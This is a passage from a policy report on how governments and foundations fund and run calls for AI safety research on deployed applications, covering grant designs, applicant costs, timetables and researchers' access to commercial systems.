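A pool can fail for practical reasons. At a webinar, one applicant said that projects were supposed to start about two weeks after the funding decision, which left no time to recruit anybody. The AI Security Institute replied that teams could build recruitment into their timetables, but that could use up much of a project lasting four to six months. A pool also depends on its leader's plans. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer, but the institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026 and expects to run other academic grants instead. Where AI companies contribute, the other partners have to protect the research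 from the companies' influence.

### Why the Alignment Project is a poor guide for applications

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists the fund's two priority questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The first could apply to a whole product, since a filter outside the model can block an action. But most of the work the institute highlighted when it announced the awards is on models or theory.

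LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a way to make training more predictable. The project closest to deployment is by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who want to design rules and incentives around AI systems in use, including what a system should remember about its users. None of the three descriptions mentions observing people using a product.

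No rule excluded such studies, and the institute told applicants that it would accept work on a particular sector and non-technical proposals that fitted the priorities. The obstacle is more that the partners have less reason to pool money for them. A better way to train models is about equally useful in Canada, Australia and the UK, but a study of how English general practices save AI-drafted notes is useful mainly in England, and an Australian ministry would reasonably ask why it should pay. Some application findings would be useful in other countries, such as the retrieval fault in the heart-disease assistant, but a funder often can't tell beforehand which ones will be.

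The Alignment Project's partners also contribute the wrong resources for research on applications. Cloud computing and advice from alignment researchers are valuable to somebody training a model, but a team that wants to study discharge summaries mainly lacks a hospital that will let it in. A pool for applications would need hospital groups, councils or insurers as partners, contributing records and staff time. Ethics approval and data agreements would also make four to six months far too short. The Alignment Project is therefore good evidence that funders can run one call across several countries while keeping different terms, but not that they could agree on whose hospital to study, because they haven't tried.

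A newer fund comes closer to supporting work on deployed products. In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, unrelated to the American ARIA pilot) announced up to $10 million for multi-agent safety, with support from Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists two tiers of projects, up to $300,000 and $300,000 to $1 million, both lasting one to two years. Schmidt Sciences manages the call. Applications closed on 8 August, and decisions were due in the autumn, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

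Pooling money fits this subject well because the risks arise between agents that belong to different organisations, so no single deployer can study them properly or fix them alone. The partners also expect market forces to deal with some of the problems and want to pay for work on the rest, so that their funding adds to what the market would do anyway.

The call covers test environments, the behaviour of agent populations, systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents in use. Only monitoring clearly requires access to real deployments, and researchers may prefer simulated marketplaces because they don't need permission to use them. The partners based the call on three of their own documents, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. This makes the programme coherent, but applicants who saw the problem differently may have found it harder to propose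 work that fit.

### Translation grants

A translation grant pays for turning research into something an organisation can use. The *Digital Trust Centre (DTC Singapore) Innovation Grant Call* (2024), from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, required every project to have an industry sponsor. The centre offered a university or research institute up to S$1 million for twelve months. Roughly a quarter to a third of that covered overheads, depending on how one reads the rule. The sponsor received none of the grant and had to contribute staff. DTC Singapore encouraged it to contribute cash as well, and the amount determined who owned the resulting intellectual property.

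The centre judged proposals on their fit with its aims, the real use case and the likely benefit to the wider industry. The call opened in June 2024, and projects could start from mid-February 2025. This eight-month wait is long for the field, because a product may change twice in that time.

Such a grant suits a fault that researchers already understand and that somebody now has to repair in a working product. To repair the retrieval fault, for example, a university could write better search software, and the company's engineers could put it into their assistant and measure the difference. The company owns the product, so the partnership gives the researchers access to it.

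A company is unlikely to sponsor a study that might embarrass it, so a funder that relies on company sponsorship won't find many new faults. Selling the sponsor ownership of the results also works against the main economic argument for public money, which is that competitors can use the findings for free. A funder could avoid much of this conflict by letting the company own the code but requiring the team to publish the fault, the test that reveals it and the size of the improvement.

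### Pairing deployers with testers

Singapore has also tried a quicker arrangement that needs no research grant. In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched organisations using language-model applications with specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the application had to be live or about to go live, the tests had to cover the application as well as the model, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or used the application.

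By May, 17 deployers had worked with 16 testers across ten industries. Twelve of the applications served an organisation's own staff and five served outside users. The testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check the applications for outside users for unsafe content. Most built test data for the particular use because nobody had a suitable set. The AI Verify Foundation advises testers to look at intermediate steps as well as final answers.

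Testing one hospital's assistant took two teams about 30 hours in total, and the cost of running the model was minimal. The assistant, at Changi General Hospital, read colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracted eight facts and recommended when the patient should come back. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe compared the assistant's output with specialists' answers for about 100 reports. The firm checked the facts separately from the recommendation and found that the recommendation was sometimes right even though a fact behind it was wrong. A test of final answers alone would have counted those cases as successes.

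The accuracy figures are confidential, as planned, and would have been rather imprecise anyway. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on 100 reports only puts an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. The foundation also accepts that 100 documents can't capture the variety of real ones.

The pilot became a permanent scheme in July 2025. Deployers and testers now choose each other through commercial discussions and have three months to test the product and write a case study, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). The case study describes the method and the difficulties but not the results. Regulators can observe unless a participant objects, and nobody certifies the product. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* said that the organisers were working towards paying part of the testers' fees through the deployer.

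The AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. One of the applications is a chatbot that gives children and young people early emotional support, a subject missing from the titles of the UK's 20 systemic safety projects. Singapore also planned to start an accreditation programme for testing firms in the third quarter of 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026).

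Pairing is good for learning how to test real products and for building a supply of testers. It reached 17 organisations in about three months, half the time DTC Singapore allowed for evaluating and approving proposals. It is weak as research because other hospitals can copy the method but can't learn how often the assistant was wrong. Deployers volunteer, so those with the worst products may stay away. The testers also hope to win the deployers as customers, which gives them little incentive to be hard on them. A public funder could pay the whole fee and require publication in return, though some deployers would then refuse to take part.

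### Computing credits

A funder can also give researchers computing power, usually as credit with a cloud company. Successful applicants to the Alignment Project can ask for cloud computing, credits to use commercial models, and dedicated hardware if security requires it. The AI Security Institute calls the computing budget "substantial" without giving a figure. The Challenge Fund decides on computing case by case.

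Computing credits make sense for experiments that train models or run them millions of times. They cost a cloud company less than their face value, so it may give them more readily than cash. But computing is a minor expense in most research on applications. The attack on computer-using agents needed perhaps a few thousand pounds' worth, and at Changi General Hospital nearly all the cost was people's time. Credits can't be used to pay a nurse to mark summaries. They can also tie a team to one supplier's models, which is a problem if the deployer uses another's. An official should therefore treat credits as an addition to a grant and check that a headline total doesn't count them as money for salaries.

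### Dividing £5 million between councils' assistants

Suppose a government has £5 million and two years to study the language-model assistants that councils use to summarise social-care files and draft letters about housing. The figures below are invented, except for the time per document, which comes from Changi General Hospital. Administration costs £200,000, leaving £4.8 million.

Thirty hours for 100 colonoscopy reports is 18 minutes each. Social-care files are longer and messier, so the example uses 36 minutes per file. At £80 an hour, a thorough test of one assistant on 1,000 files would cost about £48,000.

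The most useful question is probably how council staff should check what the assistant writes. Suppose that 4% of summaries contain a serious mistake after an ordinary check, and that a more structured check would halve this. The number of files needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

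With *p*₁ = 0.04 and *p*₂ = 0.02, this gives about 1,140 files in each group, or 2,280 in total. But if the trial assigns each member of staff to one kind of check, it will need more files, because files handled by the same person tend to be similar and each adds less information. If each person handles *m* files and the correlation between them is *r*, the total must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For 50 files each and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the trial needs about 4,500 files. Marking them would cost £216,000, which is more than the largest Challenge Fund grant, even without researchers' pay.

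The official could divide the money in three ways.

| | Small grants | One consortium | Tests first, then a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of the £4.8 million | 24 grants of £200,000 | A single award | £0.6m for tests of 12 assistants, £2.8m for a shared trial, £1.2m for six small grants, £0.2m for councils' staff time |
| Agreements on access to records | 24, negotiated separately | One standard agreement | One standard agreement |
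| Trial of 4,500 files | Too expensive for any one team | Affordable | Affordable |
| First results | About month 18 | About month 24 | About month 6 |
| Main danger | Findings that nobody can combine | One delay holds up everything | Councils refuse to publish the tests |

The small grants would cover the most subjects, including some that no official would think of. A less obvious drawback is delay. Choosing the projects might take six months. If each team then needed four months to get a council's records, a twelve-month grant would leave eight months for research. The 24 teams would have spent £1.6 million before they could begin, though some of that would go on useful preparation. But the risk of failure would be spread across many teams. If one team in five never got its records, about 19 would still finish.

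A single consortium could comfortably run the trial, use the same definition of a serious mistake everywhere, and delay most of its hiring until the councils had signed. But the official would have to settle the question at the start, with little idea of what the assistants get wrong, and the same one-in-five risk would apply to nearly the whole budget. A council might also replace its assistant halfway through the trial.

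Testing first would address the most serious of these gaps in knowledge. Commercial testers would work inside councils' own systems during the first six months, while the official chose a team for the trial. Twelve tests of 1,000 files would show roughly how common serious mistakes are, which strongly affects the trial's design. If the rate after an ordinary check were 1% and the new check cut it to 0.5%, the trial would need about 18,500 files and £890,000 for marking. The budget would still cover this, but the research team would need to know the trial's size before recruiting councils. The six small grants would fund research on unexpected faults found in the tests.

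On these assumptions the third division is best, because it spends £600,000 on finding out how to spend most of the remaining money. It also requires the most work from the official, who has to run a purchase, a trial and a small call within two years. A ministry with two people to spare would do better with the consortium, particularly if most councils used the same supplier and somebody had already tested its assistant. Small grants would be better if councils' uses had too little in common for a shared trial to make sense.

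The third division also requires each council and its supplier to agree before the first test that the error rates will be published, a condition Singapore chose not to impose. If most of them refuse, the official should move the £600,000 to the research team and have it run the first tests as part of the trial.

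## Running a call and selecting projects

Once an official has decided how to divide the money, someone has to write a call for proposals, find reviewers and choose between the bids. Much of the cost of this stage falls on applicants who never receive a grant. The UK's Systemic Safety Grants show how the process works, because the AI Safety Institute and its partners published the timetable, the terms and most of the figures. (The institute kept its abbreviation, AISI, when it became the AI Security Institute.)

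### From announcement to award

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced up to £8.5 million for the programme at the AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. The UK AI Safety Institute said it would invite proposals "shortly", but did not open the call until 15 October. The change of government after July's general election probably explains part of the wait. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first phase at £4 million, enough for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each.

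AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) gave applicants six weeks, until 26 November, to apply. Each project leader could submit one bid, with only an approximate budget at first. The leader had to work for a UK organisation, but up to 30% of the grant could go to partners abroad. Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the review.

The first sift began two days after the deadline and lasted a week. UKRI's request for volunteer reviewers, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), estimated that each would need about three hours. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. Those teams then had until 9 January to supply a detailed budget, a description of each partner's contribution, and information for financial and legal checks. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company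 NCC Group, assessed the 82 bids. AISI chose the final 20, taking account of the panel's recommendations and the programme's aims. AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants* gives 5 February 2025 as the start date for the twelve-month awards.

Reviewers had little time for each bid. If 150 people worked three hours each on 300 bids, with two readers per bid, each reader would have had 45 minutes per bid. Only 15% of the reviewers in an older survey, *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review*, said they spent three hours or less on a single proposal, although their answers included time in panel meetings. Forty-five minutes is enough to spot a bid that is off the subject or plainly unworkable, but probably not to rank the 80th bid above the 90th.

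### Success rates

The Alignment Project was about equally competitive but rejected most applicants earlier. The AI Security Institute reports that the project received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and made 60 awards. In the percentages below, "over 300" and "800+" are counted as exactly 300 and 800, so the true rates in the first and last rows are slightly lower.

| Stage | Systemic Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
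|---|---|---|
| Applicants who reached the shortlist | 82 of 300 (27%) | 101 of 800 (13%) |
| Shortlisted applicants who won | 20 of 82 (24%) | 60 of 101 (59%) |
| All applicants who won | 20 of 300 (6.7%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

Both overall success rates are low. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) found that applicants to a range of major science funders had a 10–30% chance of success. A low rate may mean that a funder had too little money for the good proposals it received, or that a broad call attracted many poor ones. AISI has not published the scores needed to distinguish between these explanations.

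The second row matters more to applicants. Three-quarters of the teams shortlisted for the Systemic Safety Grants spent part of the Christmas holidays working on budgets and partners and then received no funding. In the Alignment Project, most of the teams that did the extra work were funded.

### What the failed bids cost

Nobody appears to have measured how long the 280 unsuccessful teams spent on their applications, but researchers have surveyed applicants in other fields. For *To Apply or Not to Apply*, von Hippel and von Hippel (2015) asked 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists about their bids for federal research funding in the US. The average proposal took 116 hours of the lead researcher's time and 55 hours of a co-investigator's, a total of about 21 eight-hour working days. *Can't We Do Better?*, a cost-benefit analysis of proposal writing, cites a survey of Australian medical researchers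 in which a new proposal took an average of 38 days.

Short applications take much less time to prepare. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes four rounds of small grants for health-services research in Australia in 2012 and 2013. Applicants reported spending a median of four or five days on an application. The mean was about seven days because a few teams spent a month or more.

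The table applies these three estimates to the Systemic Safety Grants, assuming 280 failed bids, a working year of 220 days, and an invented cost of £400 a day for pay and overheads.

| Basis for the estimate | Days per bid | Total for 280 failed bids | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Australian health proposals | 7 | 1,960 days (9 years) | £0.8 million |
| American astronomers and psychologists | 21 | 6,000 days (27 years) | £2.4 million |
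| Full Australian medical proposals | 38 | 10,600 days (48 years) | £4.3 million |

The bottom row is unlikely because the call was open for only 30 working days and asked for no detailed budget. But the projects were worth up to £200,000 and many involved several organisations, so seven days per bid may be too few. At 10 to 15 days per bid, the failed applications would have cost between £1.1 million and £1.7 million, or 28% to 42% of the £4 million on offer. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites a similar estimate for the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, where grant writing consumed the equivalent of 30% to 50% of the funding.

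Not all of this work was wasted. A team may find a partner or improve an idea while preparing a bid, and AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to take their projects to the Alignment Project. But even a resubmitted proposal took 28 days in the Australian medical survey.

Working longer on a bid doesn't seem to help much. Von Hippel and von Hippel found no relation between the hours spent on a bid and its success, but researchers who submitted more bids received more money. Each researcher therefore has a reason to apply more often. If everyone does so while the budget stays the same, the success rate falls and researchers spend more time on bids in total. AISI's limit of one bid per project leader was a sensible way to discourage this.

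AISI saved applicants less time by postponing the detailed budget. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* reports that preparing the budget takes about 9% of the time spent on an application, while the case for support takes 30%, and background reading and research design take 14% each. If a bid took 15 days, each of the 218 teams that failed at the sift would have saved just over a day. A funder that wants to save applicants more time has to shorten the scientific case.

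### Delay and the replacement of models

The programme's timetable had four parts, and the longest wait before research began came before anyone could apply.

| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to opening | 22 May to 15 October 2024 | 146 |
| Opening to deadline | 15 October to 26 November 2024 | 42 |
| Deadline to start of grants | 26 November 2024 to 5 February 2025 | 71 |
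| Research | February 2025 to February 2026 | 365 |
| Total | | 624 |

OpenAI released GPT-4o nine days before the Seoul announcement. It released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, a month before applications opened. In August 2025, halfway through the projects, it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. A team that designed its study around GPT-4o in November 2024 would have been studying an old model well before its final report was due.

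Suppose a deployer changes the model in its product every six months. It would do so twice in the 436 days between the application deadline and the end of the research. Halving the 71 days between the deadline and the start of the research would save about five weeks, but both changes would usually still happen before the research ended. Faster selection is still worthwhile, but a research team has to plan for new models however quickly the funder works.

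The 146 days between the minister's speech and the opening of the call are probably the easiest part of the schedule to shorten, by drafting the call faster or before the speech. Announcing the money later would also have shortened this interval, but the research would have started no sooner. AISI drafted its call for the Alignment Project before the announcement and opened it to applicants on the day of the launch, 30 July 2025. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* scheduled the funding decisions for 5 to 19 November, 14 to 16 weeks later.

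The public had to wait longer for the results. The ELLIS Institute (2026), which employs three of the winning researchers, announced their award on 10 February, 195 days after the launch. Other funders planning calls that winter therefore couldn't see which subjects AISI had already covered. The researchers may have known for some time, so the gap doesn't prove that AISI missed its November dates.

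### Terms for a product that will change

Standard grant terms suit a study whose subject does not change during the grant. AISI allowed extensions to the Systemic Safety Grants only in exceptional circumstances under equality law, and it made teams responsible for any overspending. Teams had to report progress every quarter and tell their project officer immediately if spending departed from the agreed yearly profile by more than 5%, which is £10,000 on a £200,000 grant. The additional conditions that AISI listed do not require teams to report when the product they are studying gets a new model, although that could damage the findings far more than a departure from the spending profile.

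A call for research on applications should therefore require a version record. The record should list, for each result, the date, the exact model version, the system prompt, the search software and the documents it could reach, the tools and filters in use, and the settings that control how the model chooses its words. The model's name isn't enough, because other parts of an application can change its results. The error rate of the heart-disease assistant described earlier rose from 5% to 40% with the same model, because the search software was retrieving different passages. When a supplier won't disclose an item, the team should record what it doesn't know and repeat a few fixed test questions each week, which would reveal many unannounced changes.

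Applicants should also explain in their bid what they will do when the model changes. The best general plan is a bridging test, in which the team runs the same set of cases through the old and new versions and compares the results. The team has to save the old version's answers in advance, because the supplier may withdraw that version with little notice. If each test took 40 hours of marking, as in the earlier example of a hospital checking a software update, two tests would cost £6,400 at £80 an hour, or 3% of the largest grant. The funder should agree to a reserve for these tests at the start. It should also allow a short extension if a model change interrupts a trial, because a ban on all extensions encourages teams to ignore the new version so they can finish on time.

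Some studies examine a specific model version and may become pointless if that version is replaced. For these studies, the call needs a stopping rule that lets the team return unspent money without it counting against them. Otherwise the team will probably continue the study anyway.

A third requirement is a named deployer. A bid to study "clinical assistants" should identify a hospital, the product it uses, the person who can authorise access, and the date when access would begin. The hospital should also promise to warn the team before it changes the model. AISI asked for details of partners only after the sift, which spared weaker applicants the work. A letter from the partner adds little time to a bid, since letters of support took only about 4% of application time in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*. Persuading the hospital takes much longer, and a strict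 rule would favour researchers who already have contacts there. A funder could make some awards conditional on the team finding a deployer within three months.

The call should also let deployers claim for staff time. Under the terms of the Systemic Safety Grants, organisations that joined as "project partners" were generally expected to contribute to the project rather than claim money from it, though UKRI might cover minor costs such as travel, usually at 80%. A software company may accept those terms in return for early results, but a hospital that lends nurses to mark summaries has to replace them on the ward.

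The last term concerns dangerous findings. AISI required teams to make every reasonable effort to publish what they learned and to release their software under an open-source licence, unless UKRI agreed otherwise in writing. This is a good default for publicly funded work, but a poor one when a team discovers a working attack on agents that thousands of people use. The team could ask UKRI for an exception, but it would have to negotiate one during an emergency.

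A call could adopt the disclosure practice that is well established in software security. A team that finds a fault privately tells the organisations able to fix it, gives them a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publishes. For an application, the team may have to tell both the deployer and the developer of the model, because either might be able to fix the fault. If the fault is already hurting people, the team should tell the deployer the same day. The call should also name someone outside the companies to settle disputes about delay, and bar the funder and the deployer from suppressing a finding indefinitely.

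The Alignment Project left publication terms more open. Limits can vary with the funder, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) advised applicants to check before releasing results. A university researcher whose career depends on publishing would want to know the limits before writing the bid. There may be little chance to change them afterwards, since AISI's *How to apply* describes the funding agreement as standard and non-negotiable for projects that the British government funds directly.

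### Ways to make a call faster

A two-stage call with a very short first stage is the remedy with the clearest benefit. In the Alignment Project, applicants first described the problem in up to 500 words, the deliverables and timetable in up to another 500, and the budget in up to 200. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a researcher at AISI. That researcher could not sit on the final panel, which reduced the risk of favouritism.

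Suppose the short form took two days and the full proposal twenty. The 699 teams that failed at the first stage and the 41 that failed at the second would then have spent about 2,300 days on their applications. If all 740 had written full proposals, they would have spent 14,800 days, which is about 57 working years more.

The true saving is smaller because an easy first stage attracts more applicants. *Assessing health research grant applications* (Morgan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight one-stage competitions in a British health research programme with eight two-stage competitions held after the programme changed its process in 2015. Applications rose by about a fifth, from 912 to 1,090. Other changes over those years may have contributed, but an increase of that size would cancel only a small part of the saving in the example.

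A two-stage application process does not have to make the decision slower. For its Challenge Fund, which awards smaller grants, the AI Security Institute planned two to four weeks for the first stage, about two weeks for developing the full bid, and up to four weeks for the decision.

In a partial lottery, the funder rejects the weak bids, accepts any that are clearly outstanding, and draws lots among the rest. AISI reserved the right to use "partial randomisation" to shortlist bids for the Systemic Safety Grants, because it expected many applications. It didn't mention a draw when it announced the winners. A lottery would have been easy to defend at the shortlisting stage, since reviewers with 45 minutes per bid can't reliably rank the middling ones, and a draw has no bias towards famous universities.

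A lottery reduces the total work much less. Reviewers spent 450 hours, or 56 days, while failed applicants spent 1,960 days even on the lowest estimate above. If everyone still has to write a full proposal before the draw, nearly all of that work remains. The evidence on quality is also unsettled. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* describes how competition takes time away from research but may also affect the quality of the projects. Its framework leaves out the mechanism of competition, so it can't show whether a draw would do better than a panel. For now, a lottery is best justified as a tie-break after a short first stage.

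Rolling decisions, in which the funder judges each bid as it arrives, save teams from waiting months for the next deadline. The Challenge Fund worked roughly this way, starting each application's timetable when it was submitted. The method suits narrow problems where reviewers can tell whether a proposal is good enough without seeing the others. It is weaker for a broad call, because the funder may spend the money on decent early bids and have none left for an excellent late one. Releasing a fixed share of the budget each month would reduce that risk.

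Schemes that offer small grants can make decisions quickly. In the Australian health scheme, applicants heard within six to eight weeks, including time for an interview if they were shortlisted. But the scheme funded only 21 of 304 applications, or 6.9%, almost the same rate as the Systemic Safety Grants. The 228 eligible applications took about 1,630 days to prepare, for awards totalling AU$1.2 million. At an assumed AU$500 a day, the applicants' time cost about AU$810,000, or two-thirds of the money awarded. Shorter applications do not make a scheme efficient if the grants are also smaller and hundreds of people still apply. The study measured speed and effort, which are weak evidence of the quality of the projects.

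A private funder can go faster still. For its *Safety Research Grants*, the AI company Thinking Machines asked for a one-page summary and the researchers' CVs, and promised to review proposals within a week of the deadline. A public body could use the same one-page form for a first stage, but it would find it harder to review proposals within a week, since it has to check the finances of the organisations it pays and be able to justify its choices to auditors and to Parliament.

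Britain has also tried asking applicants for access to its public AI supercomputers to review one another's bids. Under the UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, updated in June 2026, each applicant agrees to assess up to five rival bids within three to four weeks. With 300 applicants, this could produce 1,500 reviews, or five per bid, without having to find volunteers. At an hour per review, applicants would spend about 190 working days in total on reviewing. The method would probably not have sped up the Systemic Safety Grants, whose sift took one week.

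The larger problem for safety research is confidentiality. A proposal to study prompt injection may describe an unfixed weakness in a named product, and distributed review would send it to five competing applicants. UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025) forbids reviewers from sharing what they read or putting it into a generative AI model, but the funder would have trouble detecting a breach. *AIRR access* also warns that nobody checks whether reviewers are matched to proposals in their field, so the only expertise available is that of the applicants themselves. A funder could keep the sensitive details in a separate annex for a few vetted experts.

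### Signs of a badly run call

Many faults in a call are visible from its own documents, before any research has started. An official can check for these:

- **Winners have no time to recruit.** AISI planned its final decisions on the Systemic Safety Grants for mid-January 2025, and a government press notice promised them for the end of the month. Research was to begin on 5 February, so teams had between one and three weeks to hire anybody.
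- **The dates conflict.** The same timetable put the expert panel in early January but gave applicants until 9 January to send the budgets the panel might want to see.
- **Most of the rejections come after most of the work.** If fewer than half of the shortlisted teams win, the shortlist is probably too long.
- **Rejected applicants learn nothing.** AISI told applicants to the Alignment Project that unsuccessful bids would get no individual feedback. About 700 teams failed at the first stage, but a score on each of the five published criteria would have cost little and helped them decide whether to try again.
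- **The bids cost more than the grants.** Dividing the budget by the expected number of applicants gives the most that each can spend before the call destroys value. For the Systemic Safety Grants this was about £13,300, or 33 days at £400, before counting the reviewers' time and the administration.
- **Outsiders can't tell why the winners won.** A funder that makes the final choice itself should publish how many of the panel's top-ranked projects it passed over, and its reasons in general terms.
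- **A proposal could win without naming any product, version or user.** Reviewers then have no way to judge whether the study is feasible, and the team may spend its first months looking for something to study.

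## Getting access to running systems and staying independent of companies

Even with a grant and a named hospital, a team can't start until someone lets it see the product running. Jung and colleagues could trace their heart-disease assistant's fault to its search software because they had built the assistant and could read every passage it fetched. Outsiders studying a commercial product have to ask for such records, often from several organisations.

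### Who holds the evidence

| What the team needs | Who usually holds it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The product as its users see it | The deployer, or anyone if the product is public | The team tests a model instead of an application |
| System prompt, filters and tool permissions | The deployer or its vendor | The team can't separate the model's faults from the instructions' |
| Retrieved passages and other intermediate steps | The vendor, in its logs | Search faults look like model faults |
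| Version history | The developer for the model, the vendor for the rest | The team may compare two different products without knowing it |
| Records of real use | The deployer, the vendor and sometimes the developer | The test questions may not resemble real ones |
| Incident reports and complaints | The deployer, and sometimes a regulator | The team misses harm that came after the conversation |
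| Permission to use personal data | The users and the people whom the records describe | The study may be unlawful |

Because the evidence is scattered, a hospital can sign an access agreement in good faith and then find that its vendor treats the system prompt as a trade secret, so the research team needs the vendor's signature too. This is easiest to get when the hospital is buying the product, because the vendor still wants the sale.

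Getting consent is difficult because the user is often not the person at risk. A doctor can agree to take part in a study, but the notes on the screen are about a patient who may not have agreed. In England, researchers who want to use identifiable patient records without consent have to apply through the Health Research Authority, which takes advice from a specialist committee on confidentiality. Companion chatbots raise a similar problem because their users write at length about friends and relatives who have not agreed to be studied.

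### Routes that need no new law

Researchers can question a public chatbot at little cost and without telling the company, which protects their independence, but they see only its answers. The developer's programming interface is more convenient, but it usually provides the model without the consumer product's standing instructions, memory and filters. Volunteers can supply some of what is missing by requesting a copy of the data a company holds about them, as EU and UK data protection law allows, and passing their chat histories to researchers. However, people who are ashamed of how much they use a chatbot will probably not volunteer, and they may be the people a study of emotional reliance most needs.

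Researchers get much richer evidence through an agreement with the deployer. Stanford's team could study its assistant's logs because Stanford ran the assistant. But the deployer chose the product and may not want to hear that the choice was poor. It can also end the agreement if the findings are embarrassing.

In a secure data room, researchers analyse records inside a controlled computer system and take out only results that somebody has checked. OpenSAFELY, a platform for English general-practice records, restricts access further. Researchers write their code against dummy data, and the platform runs it on the real records. This works well for counts and rates but less well for conversations, because names and other identifying details turn up anywhere in free text, and somebody has to read a transcript to judge whether the advice was sound. A data room also holds only records of what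 the application did, and the team may need to run it again with one component changed to find out why it failed.

The state's own deployments are probably the best place for a public funder to begin, because the purchase contract can guarantee researchers' access, although the ministry running the system may not welcome bad news. Studying only these deployments would leave out applications that no government runs, such as companion chatbots for teenagers.

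### Article 40 and chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, contains the strongest legal right of access. Under Article 40, "vetted researchers" can obtain non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. A research team applies to the national regulator in the country where the company is established. The team must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose its funding, keep the data secure and publish its results free of charge. Its research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors or public health, or companies' measures against them.

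The company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides, which is the main advantage over any voluntary scheme. The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025.

Article 40 covers chatbots only in part. It applies if a chatbot forms part of a designated service, as an assistant inside a large social network may, or if the Commission designates the chatbot's own search function. Having millions of users doesn't by itself make a chatbot a platform or a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold, and the Commission said it was assessing whether to designate the service. Applicants can check the Commission's current list. Designating the search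 function would still not settle whether Article 40 covers conversations in which the user never searched for anything.

A hospital's note-summariser and a council's drafting assistant fall outside Article 40. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave ministers the power to create a research-access scheme for services under the country's online safety law, but that scheme would also exclude these products. A government that wanted to include them could base a right of access on what an application does and how many people it affects, regardless of its service category.

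### Terms that forbid testing

Chatbot companies' terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or collect output automatically, and a serious safety test may have to do both. Companies usually penalize violations by closing the account, and a team that loses its accounts halfway through a twelve-month grant may have nothing to report. In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers, citing its rules against automated collection.

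Researchers also face a smaller but more frightening risk of criminal prosecution. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking statute. That policy plainly covers searching for security flaws, but it less clearly covers testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as passed, has no defence for researchers. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for people who test AI systems for bias and other harmful output, partly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' terms rather than copyright law.

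*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to close their accounts. Attackers could call themselves researchers to get the same protection. The paper suggests that companies could leave the vetting to trusted outsiders such as universities. A public funder is well placed to do this because it already checks the people and the protocol before awarding a grant. But a promise protects researchers only from the company that makes it, so a team testing a bank's assistant would need promises from both the bank and the model's developer, and protection from prosecution would require a defence in statute.

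### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until the autumn of 2026, evaluators who worked with the largest developers usually accepted terms that let the company decide what became public. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

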